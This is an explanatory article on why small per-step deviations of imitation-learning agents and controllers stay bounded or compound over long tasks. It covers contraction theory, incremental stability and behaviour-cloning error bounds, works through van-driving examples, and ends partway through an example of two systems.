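# When small deviations by an AI agent stay bounded over long tasks

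## What does it mean for an agent's deviations to stay bounded?

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings repeatedly, choosing each action based on a situation that its earlier actions helped produce. People who build agents usually compare them to a standard, such as a human expert or a controller that engineers have already checked. An agent rarely matches its standard exactly, and it may come very close at every step yet end a long task somewhere quite different, because each small deviation changes the situation in which it takes the next action. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, offers conditions under which these deviations do not add up. The question now also concerns agents built on language models. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes small per-step error rates as compounding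 when tasks grow longer, with risks that no single step reveals.

### One drive, run twice

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using 25 camera images a second. At that rate, a drive of 1,000 steering commands lasts 40 seconds. Suppose two such drives start from the same point on the same road, one steered by a controller that its engineers trust and the other by a network. Each of the network's commands puts the van up to one centimetre further to the side than the trusted controller's command would have from the same place. After 40 seconds, the two vans could be ten centimetres apart, or they could be much further apart than ten metres, the sum of 1,000 one-centimetre deviations.

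The *state* is everything about the van and the road that affects what happens next. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat it as one number, the van's sideways position in metres. A *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action, here a steering command. The *trusted baseline* is the policy whose behaviour people accept as the standard. A policy and its environment form a *closed loop*, in which each action affects the next state and the policy uses that state to choose the next action. The *horizon* is the number of steps in the task.

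The *per-step deviation* is the difference between the agent's action and the baseline's action in the same state. In the example, it is at most a centimetre. The quantity of interest is the *trajectory deviation*, or gap, which is the distance between the state the agent has reached and the state the baseline would have reached by the same step.

### The recursion and its three regimes

After t steps, the baseline is at x(t), the agent is at y(t), and the gap between them is g(t). A third, imaginary van starts at y(t), and the baseline steers it for one step to a point z.

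The agent's next position differs from z only because two policies gave different commands from the same place. Call the largest distance this can produce ε; here ε is 0.01 metres. The distance from z to the baseline's own next position, x(t+1), has nothing to do with the agent's errors. One policy, the baseline, has driven for one step from two starting points that lay g(t) apart. Suppose that a step of this kind multiplies the distance between two vans by at most λ. The gap at the next step can be no larger than the two distances together:

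g(t+1) ≤ λ g(t) + ε

The number λ is the *contraction rate*. If the baseline steers back towards the middle of the lane and removes a tenth of any offset at each step, λ is 0.9. If it holds the wheel straight on a straight road, two parallel vans stay the same distance apart, so λ is 1. If it overcorrects and each swing is one per cent wider than the last, λ is 1.01.

Starting from no gap at all, the limit after one step is ε, after two steps λε + ε, and after T steps

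ε (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1)).

When λ is below 1 this sum never passes ε/(1−λ), however long the task. When λ equals 1 every term is the same and the limit is Tε, which grows in a straight line. Above 1 it is ε(λ^T − 1)/(λ − 1), and that grows exponentially. With ε at one centimetre, the limits on the gap in metres are these:

| λ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
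| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 | none |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.7 | about 21,000 | none |

The figure of 21 kilometres means only that the limit is no longer useful. A van would hit something before drifting that far from its lane, and the factor 1.01 would then no longer apply. The column for ten steps is perhaps more instructive. Its rows barely differ, so a short trial would hardly reveal whether a loop has a ceiling.

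The rows differ because λ determines whether old slips shrink, persist or grow. A slip made k steps ago contributes λ^k ε to the present gap. At λ = 0.9, a slip shrinks to about one per cent of its original size after 44 steps, so the gap never gets much larger than ε/(1−λ), or 10ε. At λ = 1, slips stay the same size. Above 1, they grow, so the oldest contribute most. At λ = 1.01, the first one-centimetre slip accounts for about 200 metres of the final gap.

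All of these are upper limits, and an agent may do better. If λ is 1 and the one-centimetre slips fall to the left and right at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical gap after 1,000 steps is about 32 centimetres instead of ten metres. If the network always slips to the left, the gap reaches the full ten metres.

A single λ for the whole drive is also a simplification. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, nudged individual actions in twelve simulated robot manipulation tasks and measured whether the gap grew or shrank over the following steps. When the robot played out its remaining actions, the result was unclear for most states. In the rest, the gap grew more often than it shrank, and few states clearly absorbed the error. Goyal also found that growth tended to come early, so a measurement over a few steps could badly overstate the growth over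 a longer stretch.

We can use the recursion to see what happens when λ varies between steps. If the van with λ = 0.9 is at its ceiling of ten centimetres and then goes through five steps in which λ is 2, the limit on the gap rises to 3.5 metres. The limit falls back below 20 centimetres after about 34 more steps at λ = 0.9, but the van may have left the road in the meantime.

The recursion is old. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, states it for the average distance between two runs, crediting the bound to Pham, Tabareau and Slotine and its geometric series form to Diaconis and Freedman, who traced it to earlier work. Control theorists call the case where λ is below 1 *contraction*. Their main reference is a 1998 paper by Lohmiller and Slotine, although Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, found most of the results in a 1949 article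 by the mathematician D. C. Lewis. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) explains that the same kind of bound holds for states with many dimensions, up to a constant that depends on how one measures distance.

### A ceiling can still be too high

The gap is bounded, in the sense that matters for long tasks, when a single limit holds however many steps the task takes. Doubling the length of the drive, for example, doesn't raise that limit. A limit over a fixed number of steps isn't enough, because every row of the table has one, even if it is as large as 21,000 metres.

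A bounded gap can still be too large. Suppose the van has 75 centimetres to spare on either side. With λ = 0.9, the ceiling is ten centimetres, so the van stays in its lane. With λ = 0.99, the gap is still bounded, but the ceiling is one metre, and the limit passes 75 centimetres after 138 steps, or five and a half seconds. A loop with λ = 1.01 has no ceiling, but its limit is only 64 centimetres after 50 steps, so it keeps the van in its lane for a two-second drive.

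The ceiling also applies to the gap at each step, not to the total over the run. If every centimetre off the line adds a penalty, the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps even when the gap stays constant. If the gap grows linearly, the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

### Error on the expert's states and error in execution

So far we have treated ε as given, which is natural in control theory. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) compares an undisturbed run of a system with one disturbed by a limited amount at each step, and the limit must hold in every state. Such a limit is often reasonable for a gust of wind, but for a learned policy someone has to measure ε, and the result depends on which states they measure it in.

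*Imitation learning* trains a policy from the demonstrations of an expert, who serves as the trusted baseline. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, uses supervised learning to fit the policy to recorded pairs of the states the expert visited and the actions the expert took in them.

There are two ways to measure how well the clone does. The easier way is to compare the clone's action with the expert's in each of the expert's recorded states. The other is to let the clone act, so that it reaches the states its own actions lead to, and see how the run turns out. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines the error on the expert's states as the average distance between the two policies' actions there, summed over the horizon. It defines execution error as the difference between the expected cost of the clone's run and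 that of the expert's. The paper, like the field, uses *compounding error* to mean execution error that outgrows what the error on the expert's states would suggest. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in the closed loop, because success there depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy reaches.

The derivation of the recursion requires ε to limit the agent's deviation at y(t), the place the agent has reached, but the expert's recordings give the deviation at x(t), on the expert's own path. These deviations are equal while the agent is exactly on that path, but they may differ after its first slip.

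A small change to the van example shows how much this can matter. Keep the baseline with λ = 0.9, and let the clone match it to within one centimetre in the middle of the lane. Off the middle the recordings contain no examples, so let the clone's deviation there grow by 11 centimetres for every metre of offset, always in the outward direction. The recursion becomes

g(t+1) ≤ 0.9 g(t) + 0.11 g(t) + 0.01 = 1.01 g(t) + 0.01.

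The limit after 1,000 steps rises from ten centimetres to 21,000 metres, the figure in the bottom row of the table. A test on the expert's recordings would give one centimetre in either case, because the recordings never leave the middle of the lane. The loop that the clone forms with the road is less stable than before, although the baseline's stability hasn't changed.

Pomerleau had identified the difficulty by 1988, at the start of this line of research. *ALVINN* presented an earlier version of the driving network, which learned from 1,200 simulated road images and drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned in that paper that if the network were to learn from a human driver, it would need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. By 1991 the network did learn from a human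 driver, but the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no recoveries. Pomerleau created them by shifting each camera image sideways in software to make 14 more and correcting the steering direction to match.

Supervised learning assumes that test cases resemble training cases, but a policy's actions partly determine its test cases. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

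A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a human demonstrated laps of about 1,000 recorded steps each on a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to steer from them. More laps did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off. The human's laps were all much alike and included little about how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learned controller often got stuck against an obstacle, a position absent from the demonstrations. The planner would then get further ahead with every step, although the controller's own behaviour was not getting worse.

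Gaps in the data do not always lead to a large execution error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, whatever the horizon, this error cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's states if the clone's actions do not change too abruptly from state to state and its closed loop has *incremental stability*. Incremental stability means that the gap between any two runs is at most a shrinking fraction of their initial gap plus a bounded effect of the differences in their inputs. The multiple contains a factor like the 1/(1−λ) in the recursion's ceiling, with the clone's rate in place of the baseline's. That rate is hard to determine from demonstrations alone. As Goyal points out, cloning constrains very little about what a policy does once it has drifted, so whether the clone's loop reduces errors has to be measured on the trained policy and cannot be inferred from the expert.

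## How does contraction keep small deviations from adding up?

A van's state includes its heading as well as its sideways position, because a van in the middle of its lane but pointing at the verge will soon leave the middle. The gap between two vans is therefore a pair of numbers, one for position and one for heading. Each step of driving mixes them, so we can no longer read the λ of the scalar recursion off the controller. Contraction analysis, as Lohmiller and Slotine formulated it in 1998, is a way to find a λ for such systems.

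### Following two neighbouring runs

One step of the baseline's closed loop is x(t+1) = f(x(t)). If two runs are separated by a very small gap δ, the gap after one step is very nearly Jδ, where J is the *Jacobian* of f, the matrix of rates at which each part of the next state changes with each part of the present one. J usually depends on where the runs are, so the gap after many steps comes from multiplying many different matrices. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* (Lohmiller and Slotine, 2005) describes this as converting a nonlinear stability problem into a linear one that varies with time.

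If J shortened every possible δ at every state, the scalar argument would carry over at once. Often it doesn't, even in loops that behave well. Let o be the van's offset in centimetres, and let h be its heading error, expressed as the number of centimetres that the error moves the van sideways in one step. Suppose the baseline removes four tenths of each error per step:

o(t+1) = 0.6 o(t) + h(t)

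h(t+1) = 0.6 h(t)

Because these equations are linear, J is the same everywhere, with rows (0.6, 1) and (0, 0.6), and the gap between any two runs follows the same equations. Suppose two vans start at the same spot with headings that differ by one unit.

| Step | Gap in offset | Gap in heading | Ordinary distance √(o² + h²) | Weighted distance √(o² + 4h²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
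| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Measured in ordinary distance, the gap grows for two steps before it shrinks. A single step can stretch it by a factor of up to 1.28, and the scalar recursion with λ = 1.28 gives no upper bound, even though the gap eventually shrinks toward zero. Ordinary distance gives too little weight to heading error, which becomes offset in later steps. The last column counts heading double, and by that measure the gap shrinks at every step.

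The weighted distance shrinks at each step, whatever the starting gap. Its square is o² + 4h² before a step and (0.6o + h)² + 4(0.6h)² after it. Subtracting the second from 0.81 times the first leaves 0.05(3o − 4h)², which is never negative. Each step therefore multiplies the weighted distance by at most √0.81, so λ is 0.9.

A *contraction metric* generalises the weights. It is a symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero gap δ a positive squared length δᵀMδ. In the example, M has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gap shrinks by the factor λ or better if

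JᵀMJ ≤ λ²M,

which means that δᵀJᵀMJδ is at most λ²δᵀMδ for every δ. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, prove that a single constant M with λ below 1 is enough, provided the inequality holds at every state and every time step. M may also vary from state to state. The M on the left is then the one at the state where the step ends, and the M on the right is the one where it begins.

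The argument so far covers only neighbouring runs. Two vans that are far apart can be compared through a row of other vans between them, each very close to the next. One step shrinks every gap in the row to at most λ times its previous length, so the whole row shrinks to at most λ times its length too. The distance between the two end vans is the length of the shortest row that joins them, so the same bound applies to it. The inequality has to hold all along the row, including at states that neither van ever visits.

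### What the metric costs

People care about centimetres, and weighted distance is only a means of proof. To convert back, suppose the squared weighted length of any gap lies between m_min and m_max times its squared ordinary length. If the weighted gap shrinks by λ at each step, the ordinary gap after t steps is at most Cλ^t times the initial one, where

C = √(m_max/m_min).

In the example C is √(4/1), or 2. The constant leaves room for the early growth in the table, which peaks at 1.25.

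Tran and colleagues point out that both limits on the metric have to be fixed numbers. Otherwise the proof fails, because the measured gap can shrink while the real one grows. For example, a system might double every gap at each step, while a centimetre counts for only a quarter as much in the metric as it did at the step before. The measured gap would then halve at each step even though the real gap keeps doubling.

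Each of the agent's slips is at most ε in ordinary distance, and so at most √m_max ε in weighted distance. The weighted gap therefore never exceeds √m_max ε/(1−λ). Dividing by √m_min gives a bound of Cε/(1−λ) on the ordinary gap, which is C times the bound from the scalar recursion.

The choice of weights pulls C and λ in opposite directions. For slips of one centimetre, the example gives:

| Weight on heading | λ | C | Ceiling |
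|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2 | 20 cm |
| 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 14 cm |
| 10 | 0.65 | 10 | 29 cm |

All four rows describe the same van and controller. If the agent makes a one-centimetre error in heading at every step, always to the same side, the true gap settles at 6.7 centimetres, less than half the lowest ceiling in the table. So a large ceiling may mean that the loop corrects errors weakly, or only that nobody has found a good metric for it.

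Tran and colleagues prove that a smooth system has a contraction metric exactly when the gap between any two runs at time t is at most Cλ^t times the initial gap, for some C and some λ below 1. In principle, then, the method can cover every smooth system whose runs converge this way, but a failed search for a metric doesn't prove that none exists.

### Incremental input-to-state stability

A contraction metric is one way to prove a bound. *Incremental input-to-state stability* is the property itself, stated without reference to any metric. Take a system x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) with an outside input u, and run it twice, from different starting states and with different inputs. The system has the property if

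|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x′(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u(k) − u′(k)| so far)

for every pair of starting states and every pair of input sequences. The function β grows with the initial gap and fades to zero as t increases. The function γ is zero when the inputs agree and grows with their difference.

According to *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012), Angeli's 2002 work also supplied the usual test for the property, an incremental Lyapunov function. This function of two states is small when the states are close. It falls at each step, although a difference in inputs can add back a limited amount. The squared weighted distance in the van example is a simple case. *Incremental stability properties for discrete-time systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) developed the theory for systems that move in steps.

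Work on imitation learning often uses a more specific, exponential form. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, define it with two constants, C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. With steps counted from zero, it reads

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ Cρ^t |x(0) − x′(0)| + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|,

where the sum runs over the steps k from 0 to t−1. A difference in inputs at step k has its full effect one step later and then fades by the factor ρ per step. A loop that contracts at rate λ satisfies this with ρ = λ. Its C is the constant from the metric, multiplied by a further factor if one unit of input can move the state by more than one unit.

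To apply the definition to an agent, let the system be the trusted baseline's closed loop, and let u be whatever someone adds to the baseline's action. The baseline's own run has u′ = 0 throughout. The agent's run is the same system with u(k) equal to its per-step deviation. Both runs start from the same state, so the first term vanishes. If no deviation exceeds ε, then

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ Cε(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(t−1)) < Cε/(1−ρ).

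This bound does not depend on the horizon. Zhang and colleagues call C/(1−ρ) the stability constant because it converts a limit on per-step deviation into a limit on trajectory deviation. As in the scalar case, ε must limit the per-step deviation in the states the agent itself reaches.

Without the exponential form, the ceiling on the gap can be much higher. Tran and colleagues study the rule x(t+1) = x(t)/√(x(t)² + 1), under which all runs approach zero, but ever more slowly. If the baseline stays at zero and the agent adds 0.01 at every step, the gap settles at about 0.28, because the pull back toward zero is weak when the gap is small. If the agent's deviation were a thousand times smaller, the gap would settle at about 0.027, which is only ten times smaller.

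### Why returning to a fixed point is not enough

Ordinary stability concerns a single fixed point. The point is asymptotically stable if runs that start close to it stay close and eventually converge to it, as a pendulum with friction comes to hang straight down. For linear systems, this is equivalent to incremental stability, because the gap between two runs obeys the same equation as one run's distance from the fixed point. In nonlinear systems, two runs can move apart for a while even if both eventually converge to the same point.

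Tran and colleagues construct an extreme case in the plane. A reference point travels round a circle, and each step halves a run's distance from the reference and rotates the run around it by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance before the step. Every run converges quickly to the reference. Two runs that start on the same side of the reference, at distances 100 and 103.14, are 3.14 apart, and their rotation angles differ by half a turn. One step later they are on opposite sides of the reference, at distances 50 and 51.57, so the gap has jumped to 101.57. Starting further out with the same initial gap makes the jump larger, so no function β covers all cases.

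If the baseline always stayed exactly on the reference, the example wouldn't be a problem, because the agent would keep getting closer to it. The problem arises when the agent slips while the baseline is itself far from the reference and still returning to it. A task with many starting points and goals will often put the baseline in that position. However, Tran and colleagues also prove that if the runs can never leave some bounded region, and f doesn't change too abruptly within it, convergence to one reference does imply incremental stability there, though the constants may be poor.

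Trajectory deviation compares the two runs at the same step, so differences in timing also count. Suppose a controller steers a van back to the centre line and holds a constant speed. If the van brakes for a moment and then resumes its speed, it will stay in its lane but remain a few metres behind the other van for the rest of the drive. The loop contracts across the road, but its λ along the road is 1. The lag wouldn't affect a lane-keeping test, but it would matter to a driver who has to merge into a gap in traffic.

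Incremental stability does not determine where the runs go. In another of Tran and colleagues' examples, the rule x(t+1) = x(t)/2 − t/2 − 1 halves the gap between any two runs at every step, but all the runs go to minus infinity.

A loop may also have to follow a target that moves as conditions change, as when a van drives through a slowly strengthening crosswind. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, gives a bound for this in continuous time, where a larger contraction rate means faster shrinking. The run eventually stays within a distance of the moving target that is proportional to how fast conditions change and inversely proportional to the square of the contraction rate. The rate is squared because it affects both how far a given change in conditions moves the target and how far the run lags behind.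 Halving the rate would therefore double the bound for a steady disturbance and quadruple the bound for a moving target.

### Contraction that holds only near the baseline

Few controllers contract everywhere. A steering wheel turns only so far, and a correction that works for a small offset may be too weak for a large one. Suppose the scalar recursion holds with some λ below 1 as long as the gap is no larger than R. If the gap is within R now, it is at most λR + ε after the next step, and that is still within R provided

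ε ≤ (1−λ)R.

An agent that starts where the baseline starts and stays within this limit never leaves the region, however long the task. With λ = 0.9 and R = 75 centimetres, it may slip by up to 7.5 centimetres per step. If the contraction is measured in a weighted distance, the permitted slip is divided by C, which gives 3.75 centimetres per step for the van with offset and heading.

Beyond the limit, the gap can grow abruptly. In one example, the baseline moves a van at offset x metres to 0.5x + 0.5x³. This rule halves small offsets, leaves an offset of one metre unchanged, and pushes larger ones further out. Its derivative, 0.5 + 1.5x², is at most two thirds within a third of a metre of the centre, so the formula guarantees a bounded gap for slips of up to about 11 centimetres, but the loop can withstand slips of a little over 19. With a steady outward slip of 19 centimetres, the van settles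 52 centimetres from the centre. With a slip of 20 centimetres, it moves only from 52 to 60 centimetres between steps 10 and 20, so an observer might well conclude that it had settled. It then passes one metre at step 35 and is more than nine metres out by step 38.

Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026) derive a limit of the same kind in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems*. They build a controller for systems whose natural motion is unknown and has to be learned from noisy measurements. They change coordinates so that the boundary of the safe set lies infinitely far away, and then require runs to stay within a chosen radius. If the learned model were perfect, their condition would require the outside input not to exceed the feedback gain times the radius, much as ε must not exceed (1−λ)R. Model error lowers this limit. The guarantee holds with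 high probability, because the limit on model error is statistical. It also needs at least as many independent controls as state variables, so it wouldn't cover a van with an offset, a heading and a single steering wheel. Sangeerth and colleagues tested the design in simulation on two small systems.

### Finding a metric, and what it certifies

In a linear loop, M is easy to find because, once λ is fixed, the condition JᵀMJ ≤ λ²M is linear in the entries of M and standard convex optimisation software can solve it. In a nonlinear loop, J changes from state to state, so the inequality must hold at every state and M may have to vary as well. *Contraction Theory for Robust Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, 2023) reviews ways to construct such metrics by convex optimisation and represent them with neural networks. Another approach, described by Bullo and colleagues, avoids the search for M by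 arranging a neural network's parameters so that the network is contracting whatever values training gives them. This guarantees that the network is contracting on its own, but not that a policy's closed loop is, because the loop also contains the environment.

More recently, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction Actor-Critic*, trained the metric together with the policy. They argue that the classical search for a metric requires a known model of the system and scales badly. Their method first learns a model from data. One network then outputs a metric and is penalised where the contraction condition fails. A second network, the policy, receives more reward the closer it stays to a reference path, as measured by the current metric. On a simulated ten-dimensional quadrotor, the method's tracking error score was 7.1, against 14 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a simulated car,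 a much simpler linear controller did slightly better than either. Cho and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under their reward converges to the reference path if some contracting policy exists, but training may not find that best policy.

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, apply the idea to a four-legged robot holding a handstand on a moving platform. They train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a metric network. The metric network takes as input the robot's full state, which only the simulator can provide, and a penalty applies wherever the measured distance fails to shrink fast enough. The robot runs without the metric network after training. On average the policy failed in 10 per cent of trials, compared with 89 per cent for PPO alone and 38 and 100 per cent for two other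 recent controllers.

The results suggest that the penalty helps a great deal, but the theorem meant to certify contraction has a sign error. Zinage and colleagues state a ceiling on the effect of disturbances, with the same factor √(m_max/m_min) as above, provided that the loop contracts throughout the set of states that training covered and that the robot never leaves this set. Under their theorem, the loop contracts there if a sum of positive constants is smaller than α, the contraction rate they ask for. Oddly, asking for faster contraction then makes the condition easier to meet. This happens because α enters the proof with a plus sign and comes out with a minus sign. With the plus sign restored, the condition requires a sum of positive terms to be negative, which is impossible, so the theorem certifies nothing. The mathematics also assumes smooth motion, but a robot whose limbs strike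 a moving platform doesn't move smoothly. The paper still has good experimental results and a policy that approximately met the contraction condition at the states it sampled in simulation.

A penalty at sampled states doesn't guarantee stability between them, and formal verification is meant to provide that guarantee. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a neural network as the incremental Lyapunov function for a discrete-time system with unknown dynamics, then formally checks the network. If the network passes, the stability property holds for every pair of states in the region, not only the sampled ones. The theory still assumes that runs never leave that region, which has to be shown separately for each loop.

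## Why can errors explode even when the baseline is stable?

A stability certificate covers one closed loop, made up of one policy and one environment. An agent that imitates a trusted baseline is a different policy, so it forms a different loop. Engineers usually know much more about the baseline's loop than the agent's, and they would like the baseline's guarantee to cover the agent too. Whether it does depends on where they measured the agent's deviations.

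### Which loop has to contract

If the agent deviates from a contracting baseline by at most ε per step in every state it visits, the gap between their paths stays below Cε/(1−ρ), even if the agent's own loop does not contract. Suppose the baseline takes a van at offset x metres to 0.9x, and the agent takes it to 0.9x + 0.01 sin(100x), with the angle in radians. The deviation never exceeds one centimetre per step. Near the middle of the lane, however, each step of the agent's loop multiplies small offsets by about 1.9, so two vans that start a millimetre to the left and right of the centre move apart. They settle on opposite sides, each 2.9 centimetres from the centre, well within the ten-centimetre bound.

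A test on recorded demonstrations measures ε only on the baseline's own path. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the agent's deviation in the state it has reached is at most its deviation at the matching point on the expert's path, plus terms that grow with the gap between the two states. This makes the argument circular, because larger deviations widen the gap and a wider gap allows larger deviations.

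### How fast the deviation may grow off the path

Let L be the most by which the deviation can grow for each unit of distance from the baseline's path. At step k the deviation is then at most ε + L g(k), where g(k) is the gap. Putting this into the exponential form of incremental stability gives

g(t) ≤ C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) (ε + L g(k)),

with the sum over the steps k from 0 to t−1. Let G be the largest gap in the whole task. Replacing every g(k) by G can only raise the right-hand side, and the powers of ρ add up to less than 1/(1−ρ), so

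G ≤ C(ε + LG)/(1−ρ).

Moving the terms in G to one side gives (1−ρ−CL) G ≤ Cε. If ρ + CL is below 1, the bracket is positive and

G ≤ Cε/(1−ρ−CL).

This ceiling doesn't depend on the horizon. If ρ + CL is 1 or more, the inequality puts no limit on G. The step-by-step limit on the gap follows the recursion from the van example, with ρ + CL in place of λ and Cε in place of ε. In effect, the clone's behaviour off the path adds CL to the contraction rate.

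With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and ε at one centimetre, the limits in metres are these:

| L | ρ + CL | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 | none |
| 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 3.1 | about 200 million | none |

An extra five centimetres of deviation per metre of offset, from L = 0.05 to L = 0.1, is enough to remove the ceiling.

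The loop stays stable for any L below (1−ρ)/C. When the baseline contracts weakly, each slip lasts longer and the deviation has less room to grow. At ρ = 0.99, the clone must add less than one centimetre of deviation per metre of gap. Control theorists call this a small-gain condition, meaning that a disturbance must shrink each time it passes from gap to deviation and back.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because L limits the size of the deviation but not its direction. The table describes a clone that always errs outward. A clone that steers back towards the middle by 12 centimetres more than the baseline for every metre it is off-centre also has L = 0.12, but its loop contracts at 0.78, which is faster than the baseline's.

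L also matters only near the path. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the gap never exceeds a chosen distance η if the deviation is small enough everywhere within η of the expert's path. In the exponential form, which Simchowitz and colleagues use, "small enough" means at most (1−ρ)η/C. The proof uses the same step-by-step argument as the one for contraction that holds only near the baseline. In the row with L = 0.05, the deviation 20 centimetres from the path is at most two centimetres, which is the most the condition allows for η = 0.2. Checking this condition requires knowing both policies throughout a tube around the path, but the recordings contain only the path.

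Loops that respond very weakly to small inputs, such as a van with some play in its steering, are an exception. Pfrommer and colleagues show that if the gap shrinks faster than in proportion to the deviation, matching the expert closely enough on the expert's own path is sufficient, whatever the value of L. They tested this on a simulated ten-dimensional system in which the response grew as a power of the input. Plain cloning got markedly worse once the power fell to about 1, roughly where their theorem stops applying. The exception doesn't cover loops that respond in proportion to small inputs, as linear ones do.

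### When the agent's own loop is stable

Incremental stability of the agent's own loop breaks the circle. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound on execution error, mentioned earlier, then applies. It multiplies the error on the expert's states by

C(2 + K)/(1−ρ)

where C and ρ describe the agent's loop, and K limits how much the agent's action changes per unit of change in the state. The cost at each step may change by at most one unit per unit of change in state or action.

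The proof compares hypothetical runs that share a starting point. In run k, the expert acts for the first k steps and the agent acts from then on, so the agent takes every action in run 0 and the expert takes every action in the last run. Two neighbouring runs are identical until one step, where one uses the expert's action and the other uses the agent's. Both actions respond to the same state on the expert's path, so a test on the recordings measures the difference between them. The agent then acts in both runs, and because its loop is stable, the effect of that difference fades. The total effect on the states is at most C/(1−ρ) times the size of the original difference. Adding these effects over all neighbouring pairs gives the bound, with the factor 2 + K appearing because the cost includes actions as well as states.

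Bounding the gaps therefore requires a stable baseline loop if deviations are measured in the agent's states, and a stable agent loop if they are measured in the baseline's states. Both routes give the same bound for the clone with L = 0.05. Its own loop takes offset x to at most 0.95x + 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, its deviations on the recordings add up to ten metres. Since 1/(1−0.95) is 20, its gaps add up to at most 200 metres, or an average of at most 20 centimetres per step, which is the ceiling in the table.

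In *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) restricted training to policies whose closed loop has a set degree of incremental stability. When the expert's closed loop contracts, the number of demonstrations that suffices for a given total error doesn't depend on the horizon. It grows with the number of policy parameters and the inverse square of the error. When the expert's loop converges more slowly than exponentially, their bound on this number grows with the horizon, and in one example it grows as the cube of the horizon.

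They also give a small example of how errors can grow without the constraint. The environment doubles two of its coordinates at every step, and the expert cancels both at once. Nearly all runs start along the first coordinate, but one in m starts along the second. For large m, a set of m demonstrations has at least an 18 per cent chance of containing none of these rare runs. A policy that corrects only the first coordinate fits such a set perfectly, but in a rare run the state doubles at every step. Over T steps, the error averaged over all starts is at least 4(2^T − 1)/m, which is more than four million with 1,000 demonstrations and 30 steps.

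The constraint is difficult to enforce because it must hold throughout a region of states and requires a known or learned certificate for the expert. Tu and colleagues approximated it with a penalty during training. On a simulated ten-dimensional system, the penalty cut the clone's median final distance from the expert from 0.34 to 0.15 for the most stable expert, but only from 2.07 to 1.90 for the least stable. On a linear system, they saw a small benefit, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce. They left the constraint out of their robot experiments.

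More recent results also suggest that a penalty helps but does not solve the problem. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports average success rates for policies that predict one action at a time, across 51 simulated and robotic-style manipulation tasks. Plain cloning succeeded in 0.5 per cent of runs. Stable-BC, which also trains the learned loop towards stability, reached 9.8 per cent, and none of the four other variants reached 2 per cent.

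### Two systems that fit the same demonstrations

An algorithm that has only recordings cannot check whether the agent's loop is stable, because the loop includes the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors can therefore explode even when the environment is stable by itself. Their argument uses a "challenging pair" of small systems that have different experts but identical demonstrations.

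In both systems the state has two coordinates, p and q, and the action consists of two numbers, u and v, which the environment adds to the next state. With the pair's adjustable parameter μ set to 1/2, one system, which we can call the drifting system, follows

p(t+1) = 1.5 p(t) + 0.75 q(t) + u(t)

q(t+1) = −0.75 p(t) + v(t).

The other, the flipping system, follows

p(t+1) = −0.875 p(t) + 0.75 q(t) + u(t)

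q(t+1) = v(t).

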